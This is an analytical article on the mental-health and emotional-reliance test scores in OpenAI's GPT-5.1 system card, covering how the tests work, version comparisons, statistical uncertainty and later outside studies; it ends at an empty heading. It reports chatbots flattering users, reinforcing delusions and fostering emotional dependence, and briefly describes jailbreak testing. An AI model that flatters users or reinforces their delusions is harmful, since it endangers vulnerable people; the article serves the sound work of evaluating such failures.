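# Mental-health and emotional-reliance results in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 system card

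## What do the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests measure, and why were they added?

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is a safety report on two models that OpenAI began adding to ChatGPT on 12 November 2025. It was the first report on a new model to include two test categories that OpenAI had introduced sixteen days earlier. The mental health category covers conversations in which a user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (an abnormally elevated, driven state). The emotional reliance category covers output that supports unhealthy emotional dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. In both categories, GPT-5.1 Instant scored far above the August 2025 version of its predecessor, GPT-5 Instant, and somewhat below the October version.

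### The models and the router

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's safety tests and safeguards. The GPT-5.1 card is an addendum that updates OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025. GPT-5.1's safeguards were largely those OpenAI had described for GPT-5, so the addendum mostly reports new test scores.

GPT-5.1 Instant was ChatGPT's fast default model, while GPT-5.1 Thinking reasoned at length before answering. In the launch announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), OpenAI described both as warmer in tone than the models they replaced. A warmer tone is a natural reason to check for emotional reliance, although OpenAI did not make this connection in the system card. OpenAI removed both models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

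Many users let a router, software that picks a model for each message, choose for them. When GPT-5 launched, the router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests to think hard. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the router would also pass a conversation to a reasoning model if the system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had applied safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, added in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and works message by message, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask.

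On 3 October, OpenAI changed where the router sent messages from users in distress. It had updated GPT-5 Instant and judged that it handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. For users on the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model, the router now sent these messages to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because each one describes a single model, and a distressed user may get an answer from a different one. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI mentions routing to "specific safer models" as a further step it could take if measurements after launch showed a need for it.

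### What led to the tests

OpenAI had studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT only once before 2025. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though that pattern alone does not show that heavy use caused them. The findings came out in March 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation for *The New York Times*. That month, OpenAI's executives began receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

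On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, which flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Its engineers traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report finding nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

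On 4 August 2025, OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Three days later, it wrote in the GPT-5 card that it was working towards reliable benchmarks for these problems, which it found hard to measure because they were very important but seemed rare.

Then, on 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised their son on how to kill himself (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025). OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused the death, and said in its filing that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

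OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raine suit was filed. In it, the company said it was working on safety improvements in emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also admitted that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. For example, a model might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

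The 3 October update to GPT-5 Instant was the main result of this work. On 27 October, OpenAI promised in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) to add both new categories to its standard safety testing for future models. A companion document, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), defined the two tests and gave the first scores.

Seven more lawsuits were filed on 6 November, too late to have prompted the tests. Ortutay (2025), in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*, reported that four of them concerned people who had died by suicide. Another plaintiff, Alan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario, says that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness. The new categories are aimed at cases like his. OpenAI already had separate categories for suicidal or self-harm intent and for instructions, which cover most of the Raine family's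 allegations.

### How the test works

Both categories belong to Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's internal set of difficult conversations drawn from real use. The conversations cover several languages and run over many turns. OpenAI built the set because its recent models were passing almost everything in the older one, so small changes no longer showed up in its results.

Each test begins with a conversation that has already gone wrong or is likely to. OpenAI built the two new sets around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". The conversations are typically very long and include bad replies from past models. For example, a user might have spent hours describing a secret message hidden in licence plates while an older model agreed. The model under test receives that history and has to write the next reply. To answer well, it has to change the course of the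 conversation, and OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards were weakest in this situation.

A grader, which is another language model, then judges whether the new reply breaks the relevant OpenAI policy. The score, called not_unsafe, is the share of replies that do not:

not_unsafe = replies that do not break policy ÷ all replies graded

The failure rate is one minus that figure, so a score of 0.926 means the grader found a violation in about 7 out of 100 replies.

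OpenAI picked these conversations for being hard, so the 7 in 100 failures do not mean that 7 in 100 distressed users get a harmful answer. The company warns in both cards that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. The tests also set only a minimum standard, since a reply can stay within policy and still be clumsy or of little help.

### What OpenAI wants the model to write

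OpenAI's October post includes two sample exchanges that show the intended behavior more clearly than the definitions do. In the emotional reliance example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The sample reply begins with thanks, then explains that the model is there to add to the good things people offer, not replace them. It also mentions that people can surprise and challenge us in ways a screen cannot, and ends with a question about what makes these conversations feel easier.

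In the mental health example, which comes after many earlier messages, the user writes that a vessel has hovered over the house, that aircraft are targeting them, and that "they are stealing my thoughts" and inserting new ones. The reply acknowledges the fear, then states directly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It offers a grounding exercise (naming things one can see, touch and hear), explains how stress can make neutral events feel hostile, and suggests speaking to a professional, a doctor or a trusted friend. It also gives the US crisis line number and ends by asking which part is most frightening.

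Mania can be harder to spot because the user may sound happy. In its August statement, OpenAI described someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT at the time might have missed the danger, treated the remark as play and reinforced the belief by responding with curiosity. OpenAI wanted the model to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest.

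On the day it published the tests, OpenAI added the same aims to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The guidance on self-harm now also covers delusions and mania, where the model should acknowledge feelings without endorsing false beliefs. A new section on real-world ties discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI is concerned about exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, rather than attachment in general.

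### The October results

OpenAI supported the October update with automated tests, estimates from live traffic and ratings by clinicians.

| Evidence on the October version | Compared with | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated score, more than 1,000 hard conversations per category | August version | 27% to 92% | 50% to 97% |
| Undesired replies in live traffic (estimate) | August version | down 65% | down about 80% |
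| Undesired replies on hard conversations, rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | down 39% (n=677) | down 42% (n=507) |

The companion card gives the automated scores more exactly, with mental health rising from 0.273 to 0.926 and emotional reliance from 0.507 to 0.976 (the November card has different figures for the same two models). Failure rates therefore fell by about 90% and 95%. Part of that drop is because OpenAI chose conversations on which its existing models did badly, so the August version was bound to start low.

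The improvement looks smaller in live traffic and smaller again in the clinicians' ratings, which is a little surprising because the clinicians were comparing against GPT-4o. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already produced over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October version improved on GPT-5 by another 65%, one would expect the gap with GPT-4o to be well above 39%. The figures come from different conversations and different judges, so they need not contradict each other. But the clinicians' ratings show by far the smallest improvement, and they are the only figures here based on human professional judgement.

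The raters came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 of them contributed to the work. Some wrote ideal replies or advised on the approach, and psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 model responses. These included a separate set on suicide and self-harm, where undesired replies fell by 52% (n=630). The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. An automated score of 97% is therefore best read as a measure of compliance with OpenAI's written policy, since clinicians would not agree on 97% of the replies.

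The automated scores come from offline evaluations, which test a model on a set of conversations outside live use. These tests can be repeated on every new model, and they focus on hard cases that rarely come up in ordinary use. The 65% and 80% figures come from online measurements, which estimate how often undesired replies occur among real users. Online measurement can detect changes in how people behave with a new model, which a fixed set of old conversations cannot, but it is limited by how rare the events are.

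OpenAI estimated that in a given week around 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and around 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It gave the same 0.15% estimate for users whose conversations contain explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and the groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% comes to about 560,000 people and 0.15% to about 1.2 million, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

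The signs are even rarer when counted by message, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.03% for emotional attachment. If a detector caught every true case at a rate of one message in 10,000, and wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 of the remaining messages, about half of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, compares it to screening for a rare disease, and cautions that small differences in method can change the reported numbers significantly.

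Undesired replies are harder to measure before a launch. OpenAI took its early online measurements of GPT-5.1 during A/B tests, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. These tests were relatively small and undesired replies are extremely rare, so the results had wide error bars and OpenAI continued measuring after release.

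## How did GPT-5.1 score against earlier versions of GPT-5?

OpenAI published exact scores for GPT-5.1 only from its offline evaluations. In the November card, it compared three generations of Instant and two of Thinking on these evaluations.

| Model | Mental health score | Failure rate | Emotional reliance score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.251 | 74.9% | 0.688 | 31.2% |
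| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.944 | 5.6% | 0.986 | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 11.7% | 0.945 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 53.4% | 0.812 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 31.6% | 0.785 | 21.5% |

GPT-5.1 Instant failed about twice as often as the October version on mental health and about four times as often on emotional reliance. In 1,000 conversations as hard as those in the tests, that would mean 61 more replies that break policy on mental health and 41 more on emotional reliance.

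GPT-5.1 Thinking failed about two fifths less often than GPT-5 Thinking on mental health, though it still failed in almost a third of those conversations. On emotional reliance, it failed about a seventh more often than GPT-5 Thinking.

### August or October as the baseline

GPT-5.1 Instant scored much better than the August version of GPT-5 but worse than the October version in both mental health and emotional reliance. It had more than 80% fewer failures than the August version in each category, and kept about 91% of the October update's gain in the mental health score and 86% of the gain in emotional reliance.

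Both comparisons are correct. The October version had been rolling out for 40 days when GPT-5.1 launched, so it is the right baseline for judging what the new release changed for users. The August version is useful for checking whether the autumn's safety work carried over to GPT-5.1, and most of it did.

OpenAI called GPT-5.1 Instant's results a "slight regression" from the October version in each category, and wrote that overall both new models showed "comparable safety performance" to their predecessors.

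"Slight" fairly describes the drop in scores but understates the rise in failures. Mental health fell by 0.061 and emotional reliance by 0.041, after the October update had raised them by 0.693 and 0.298. In the hard mental health conversations, the chance of a reply that breaks policy rose from about 1 in 18 to about 1 in 9, and for emotional reliance it rose from about 1 in 70 to 1 in 18. The emotional reliance failure rate started very low, so grading a few conversations differently would change the size of that fourfold rise quite a lot.

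When OpenAI announced improvements in October, it led with the change in failures, a 65% to 80% reduction in undesired replies. Expressed the same way, the November offline results would be increases in undesired replies of about 110% for mental health and 290% for emotional reliance. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the October percentages came from live traffic. Even so, a reader who saw "65% to 80%" in October and "slight" in November would probably underestimate how much of the reduction in failures had been lost.

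"Comparable" describes the whole set of tests more accurately. A simple average over all 13 categories in the Production Benchmarks rises from 0.910 to 0.922 for Instant and falls from 0.885 to 0.883 for Thinking, but scores in some individual categories change by large amounts.

OpenAI did not mention the regressions in its launch announcement, which referred readers to the card for more on safety. The same announcement described GPT-5.1 Instant as ChatGPT's most used model. Paid subscribers, but not free users, could go back to GPT-5 for three months through a menu of older models.

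### Thinking stayed behind Instant

GPT-5.1 Thinking failed the mental health test 2.7 times as often as GPT-5.1 Instant, and the emotional reliance test almost four times as often. The gap was wider between the earlier models. GPT-5 Thinking failed the mental health test more than nine times as often as the October version, and the emotional reliance test 13 times as often.

OpenAI wrote in its release note of 3 October that the updated Instant performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on conversations showing acute distress. That is hard to reconcile with the November scores, in which Instant was far better with delusions and mania. One possible explanation is that the claim also covered suicide and self-harm, where GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than the October version of Instant (0.959 against 0.893 on self-harm intent, and 0.979 against 0.943 on self-harm instructions). Averaged over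 all of these, Instant might have been about as good as GPT-5 Thinking, or even better. OpenAI gave no figures with the claim.

OpenAI's decision in September to send distressed users to reasoning models made sense at the time, because GPT-5 Thinking beat the August version of Instant in both new categories. After the October update, Instant scored higher than Thinking, most likely because OpenAI applied the update to Instant alone. OpenAI began routing distressed users to Instant at the same time. It did not reroute those who had selected Thinking themselves, so they may have stayed with the model that scored worse.

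### Early results from live traffic

OpenAI reported only the direction of change and the level of statistical confidence for the online measurements. The table shows these alongside the offline results, comparing GPT-5.1 Instant with the October version and GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking.

| Topic | GPT-5.1 model | Offline | Online | Confidence in online result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Instant | Worse | Slightly better | Low |
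| Mental health | Thinking | Better | Slightly better | Low |
| Emotional reliance | Instant | Worse | Worse | Low |
| Emotional reliance | Thinking | Slightly worse | Better | High |
| Self-harm and suicide | Instant | Slightly better | No change | Low |
| Self-harm and suicide | Thinking | Slightly worse | Better | Low |

Only Instant's emotional reliance result declined in both kinds of measurement. Neither measurement is conclusive, but they come from different conversations, so together they are stronger evidence of a real decline than either is alone.

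OpenAI added that GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version on emotional reliance in live traffic. This is limited reassurance, because the October update had cut undesired replies by about 80%. For every 100 undesired replies from the August version, there would have been about 20 from the October version, and GPT-5.1 Instant could have produced 25 or 90 and still fitted OpenAI's description.

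For Thinking, the online and offline results on emotional reliance point in opposite directions, and this is the only online result in which OpenAI had high confidence. The two results could both be right, because the offline conversations include bad replies from older models, whereas in live use GPT-5.1 Thinking will have written many of the earlier replies itself. If it encourages attachment less at the start, fewer conversations will reach the point where the offline test begins. OpenAI did not explain the disagreement in the card.

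On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant's offline failures doubled while its online result improved slightly. The online improvement is too uncertain to offset the offline decline, particularly for the long and severe conversations that the offline test covers. GPT-5.1 Instant may still have handled more ordinary cases at least as well as the October version.

### The rest of the card

Judging by the card's other tests, GPT-5.1 Instant became less safe mainly in these two categories rather than in general.

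| Test (not_unsafe score) | October version | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.745 | 0.836 | 0.815 | 0.747 |
| Hate | 0.806 | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.839 |
| Sexual content | 0.951 | 0.917 | 0.906 | 0.895 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.901 |
| Violence | 0.953 | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.930 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.959 | 0.958 |
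| Self-harm instructions | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.979 | 0.950 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.850 | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.967 |
| Self-harm prompts with images | 0.975 | 0.960 | 0.976 | 0.936 |

GPT-5.1 Instant scored higher than the October version in seven of the 13 Production Benchmarks categories, the same in one and lower in five. Scores fell most in mental health and emotional reliance. They rose most in harassment and hate, by 0.091 each.

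Instant also improved sharply on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Its failure rate fell from 15.0% to 2.4%. To test this, OpenAI inserts a known jailbreak into a request for disallowed content and grades the reply under the same policies. As with the Production Benchmarks, the test set is weighted towards hard cases. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December with GPT-5.2, explains that the company removed examples on which all its models were consistently safe.

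GPT-5.1 Instant became better at resisting attempts to extract forbidden material, but worse at responding to people who were losing touch with reality or growing too attached to the model. The right response to a jailbreak is usually to refuse. A lonely or deluded user may not be asking for anything forbidden, and the model has to keep talking without going along with the user's view of things.

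GPT-5.1 Thinking declined more broadly, scoring below GPT-5 Thinking in ten of the 13 categories and above it in only two, personal data and mental health. OpenAI acknowledged "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content. Scores fell much more on sexual content involving minors than on other sexual content, with the failure rate rising from 4.7% to 9.9%. The failure rate on self-harm instructions rose from 2.1% to 5.0%, and OpenAI did not comment on that increase.

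The claim that Thinking's performance was comparable therefore depends heavily on the mental health category. Without it, Thinking's average falls from 0.920 to 0.900.

On self-harm prompts that include an image, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.936, down from 0.976 for GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI acknowledged as a regression. Grading errors may explain part of the drop. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 in December, its staff read through the failures on this test and found that the grader had wrongly marked some replies as violations. But GPT-5 Thinking was presumably scored by a similar grader, so these errors alone may not explain the drop.

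### What OpenAI said it would do next

OpenAI released both models knowing about these results. In the card, it said it would continue the online measurements and further investigate performance on mental health and emotional reliance. For emotional reliance, it also committed to improving the models' behaviour and updating its safeguards where needed. For Thinking, it said it was already working on harassment, hate, sexual content and self-harm prompts with images.

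OpenAI did not give a date or target score for any of these commitments. It also did not say in the card what score in either new category would be low enough to delay a release.

On 11 December, 29 days after the GPT-5.1 launch, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and published the new model's offline mental health and emotional reliance scores beside those of GPT-5.1, which had not changed. In the accompanying card, OpenAI wrote that results on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance "were lower for GPT-5.1". GPT-5.2 Thinking improved to 0.915 on mental health and 0.955 on emotional reliance. GPT-5.2 Instant reached 0.995 on mental health but fell again on emotional reliance, to 0.938.

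## How much can the scores show, and what did later tests find?

OpenAI published scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant in two cards 16 days apart, and the figures do not match.

| Model and category | Card of 27 October | Card of 12 November |
|---|---|---|
| August version, mental health | 0.273 | 0.251 |
| August version, emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 |
| October version, mental health | 0.926 | 0.944 |
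| October version, emotional reliance | 0.976 | 0.986 |

The August version's emotional reliance score changed the most, with a failure rate of 49% in the first card and 31% in the second. In October OpenAI had described sets of more than 1,000 conversations per category. With sets that large, chance would typically move the rate by about 2 percentage points, far less than the 18 seen here, so OpenAI probably changed the conversations, the grader or the policy behind it. OpenAI had warned in October that the new tests "may evolve over time", but in November it did not explain the changes.

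Scores in older categories also changed between the two cards. In the October card, the update raised Instant's score on self-harm intent from 0.874 to 0.933. In the November card, the versions before and after the update both scored 0.893.

Scores are therefore safe to compare only within a single card. GPT-5.1 Instant's mental health score is 0.061 lower than the October version's score in the November card, but 0.043 lower than the October version's score in the earlier card.

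### Could chance explain the declines?

A score comes from a sample of conversations, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For the gap between two scores, p₁ and p₂, each based on n independent conversations, it is:

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

If two models were equally good, a gap of more than two standard errors would appear about one time in 20. OpenAI gave no sample sizes or confidence intervals for these scores in the November card, so the table below uses two assumed sample sizes.

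| Change in the November card | Size | Standard errors if n = 1,000 | Standard errors if n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | −0.061 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Instant, emotional reliance | −0.041 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Thinking, mental health | +0.218 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | −0.027 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5.1 Thinking's gain on mental health is too large to be chance at either sample size. Its decline on emotional reliance could easily be chance, since a decline that small would reach two standard errors only with nearly 1,800 conversations. This makes it less surprising that Thinking improved in live traffic.

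Whether Instant's two declines are distinguishable from chance depends on the sample size. Both pass two standard errors at about 170 conversations, and if the November sets were as large as those OpenAI described in October, both are well beyond chance. The December card offers a small clue about the sample size, because GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.995 on mental health. If every graded reply counts equally, that score requires at least 182 replies (one failure in 182 rounds to 0.995, but one in 181 rounds to 0.994). With 182 independent cases, the mental health decline would be about 2.1 standard errors. This assumes that OpenAI used the same set in November and December, and that each reply came from a different conversation.

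The formula also assumes that the two models faced different conversations. OpenAI very likely gave them the same ones, in which case a paired test, which compares the results conversation by conversation, can provide stronger evidence from the same data. Suppose the October version failed 6 of 100 conversations and GPT-5.1 Instant failed 12, which gives scores of 0.94 and 0.88 regardless of which conversations they failed. If GPT-5.1's 12 failures included all 6 of the October version's, their results would differ on only 6 conversations, and GPT-5.1 would have done worse in all of them. Six coin tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence of a real decline. If the models failed entirely different conversations, their results would differ on 18, and GPT-5.1 would have done worse in 12 of them. Eighteen coin tosses split at least that unevenly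 about 24% of the time.

This calculation is called McNemar's test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports one comparing GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on the Production Benchmarks. A drop of 0.051 on sexual content was statistically significant, while a larger drop of 0.077 on hate was not. The size of a decline is evidently a poor guide to whether it is real. OpenAI has not published a paired result for the November declines.

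### Selection and grading

Building the tests from existing models' failures lowers those models' scores in particular. For example, if two equally safe models each fail 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, with 50 failures in common, a test made only from the older model's failures would give the older model a score of 0 and the newer one 0.5. Real models' answers vary between runs, so the effect would be weaker in practice, but in the same direction.

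The August version's mental health score therefore probably exaggerates how far it was behind, while the October version's scores may be too high. OpenAI worked on that update and on the tests in the same period, to address the same kinds of failure. If it trained the October version on conversations resembling those in the test, that version's scores would be somewhat inflated, and GPT-5.1 would have scored lower partly because it fit the test less closely. OpenAI has not said whether it did this.

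Grading errors matter most when scores are high. The October version's emotional reliance score of 0.986 means 14 failures in 1,000 replies, and a grader that wrongly failed 1% of acceptable replies would account for about 10 of them. But an equal error rate for both models would not explain GPT-5.1 Instant's decline, because removing 10 failures from each would leave about 4 for the October version and 45 for GPT-5.1 Instant. The grader would have to wrongly fail GPT-5.1 Instant's replies more often, for example by classifying their warmer tone as encouragement of attachment. That is possible, and OpenAI's staff found wrongly failed replies on two other tests in December, one using images and one using jailbreaks.

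The not_unsafe score records only whether a reply avoids violations, so even a perfect grader would miss much of what makes a reply good. If a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, a reply that curtly denies it and adds a crisis number might pass, and would then count the same as a better reply that calms the user down and asks when they last slept. A model could also avoid emotional-reliance violations by being cold. Clinicians who rated replies in October disagreed with one another in roughly a quarter of cases.

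OpenAI later made a similar criticism in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026), writing that most evaluations had focused on emergencies and measured success with "broad, predefined criteria". More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped the company develop the new benchmark, which also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships.

### GPT-5.2 in December 2025

The first scores after November came with GPT-5.2. OpenAI wrote that the new models "especially improve" on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

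| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.915 | 0.955 |

OpenAI's description fits every result except Instant's emotional reliance score, which fell by 0.007. With 1,000 conversations, that is less than one standard error, so it is best read as no change. That is still disappointing, because it left GPT-5.2 Instant 0.048 below the October version's November score. Assuming OpenAI was still using the same test, it had repaired the mental health decline within a month of releasing GPT-5.1, but not the emotional reliance decline.

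The December card only weakly confirms GPT-5.1's scores. All four GPT-5.1 figures in the table match the November card to three decimal places, but several of GPT-5.1 Thinking's scores in other categories changed. Its score on sexual content involving minors, for example, rose from 0.901 to 0.935. OpenAI most likely reran some categories and copied the mental health and emotional reliance figures from the November card.

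That 0.034 change in a month is larger than the decline in Thinking's emotional reliance score in November. OpenAI says it takes comparison figures from the latest version of each model, so a small update to GPT-5.1 Thinking could partly explain the change.

### Simulated users

By early 2026 the original tests had little room left to show improvement, at least on mental health. In March OpenAI introduced dynamic evaluations in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). A simulated user talks with the model over many turns and reacts to its replies, so a poor early reply can change the course of the conversation. A grader checks all of the model's messages, whereas the older tests graded a single reply.

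OpenAI kept the name not_unsafe but changed the score to measure the share of assistant messages that do not break policy. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.832 on mental health, so about one message in six broke policy. This score cannot be compared with its 0.883 in November, which was a share of conversations.

The new score also does not give the share of conversations that went wrong, which matters a good deal for a user sliding into a delusion. If there were 100 conversations with 20 assistant messages each (OpenAI did not give the real numbers), a score of 0.832 would mean 336 bad messages. They could all fall in 17 conversations that were bad almost from start to finish, or they could be spread across all 100, with three or four in each.

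OpenAI ran the dynamic tests again for the May card.

| Model | Mental health, March 2026 | Mental health, May 2026 | Emotional reliance, March 2026 | Emotional reliance, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.945 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 0.999 | – | 0.963 |

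On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant scored far below its successors both times, and noise could not plausibly explain a gap of 0.17 or 0.18 unless the test was very small. This makes it harder to blame the weakness OpenAI found in November on long histories full of older models' errors, because the replies in these later tests were GPT-5.1's own. Selection may have widened the gap, since OpenAI also built these tests around cases that existing models handled badly, and by then GPT-5.1 was one of those models.

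The emotional reliance results are much less clear. GPT-5.1 Instant's failure rate fell from 5.5% to 2.4% between March and May, and GPT-5.2 Instant's fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Because both fell, OpenAI probably changed something in the test. In May the newest model, GPT-5.5 Instant, did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI reported that the emotional reliance regressions in the May card were not statistically significant, and that it had seen no increase in undesired replies during online tests.

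OpenAI left the October version and GPT-5.1 Thinking out of both tables. The dynamic tests show that GPT-5.1 Instant was worse than later models on mental health, but without the October version they do not retest whether it was worse than the model it replaced.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI stopped including GPT-5.1 in the comparisons in August 2026. Its system card *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and compares them with three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant and with GPT-5.3 Instant.

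| Dynamic test, August 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, only the drop on self-harm was statistically significant. OpenAI again saw no matching increase in live tests and said it would look into why the two kinds of measurement gave different results.

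By this point OpenAI was warning readers that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.924 on the dynamic self-harm test in May and 0.816 in August, so its measured failure rate more than doubled.

The August card also included the first separate tests for users under 18, for whom OpenAI holds its models to stricter standards. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance and Luna scored 0.927, compared with 0.927 to 0.944 for the GPT-5.5 versions. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference.

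In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three dynamic tests. An appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as the GPT-5.6 models of the same names. OpenAI has since added MentalHealthBench alongside the dynamic tests, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and again for GPT-6.1 Terra in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

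### Tests by outsiders

Independent researchers have tested models released before and after GPT-5.1, but their main published findings do not include a separate GPT-5.1 score for delusions or attachment.

The later test closest to GPT-5.1's release came from psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK. They found that the free version of ChatGPT still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* (2025). The article appeared on 2 December, three weeks after the release, and called the model "ChatGPT-5". The psychologists could have tested either the October version or GPT-5.1 Instant, depending on when they ran their conversations.

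In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London released a test of five chatbots. IBTimes UK reported that they wrote a character called Lee, whose casual interest in the idea that reality is a simulation grew into a delusion over 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini often reinforced the delusion, while GPT-5.2 and Claude gave safer responses, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026). This result agrees with OpenAI's high mental health scores for GPT-5.2, but the test used only one character and did not include GPT-5.1.

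Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a far larger test on 31 August 2026. The test covered more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

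The top of that newer range is much worse than OpenAI's recent scores of 0.98 and above would suggest. Transluce's range covers models from several developers. Transluce also counted conversations, whereas OpenAI counts messages, so a model could look good on one measure and mediocre on the other.

OpenAI runs its current tests on the model alone, without the extra safeguards in ChatGPT, so the product might be safer than the scores suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce access to compare their consumer apps with the versions they sell to developers. Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that point users to help.

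## How did outsiders receive the results?

Few people outside OpenAI wrote about GPT-5.1's mental health and emotional reliance scores. More wrote about the model's warmer tone. Press criticism of OpenAI's mental health testing mostly concerned the October figures or the later GPT-5.2 card.

### Comments on the scores

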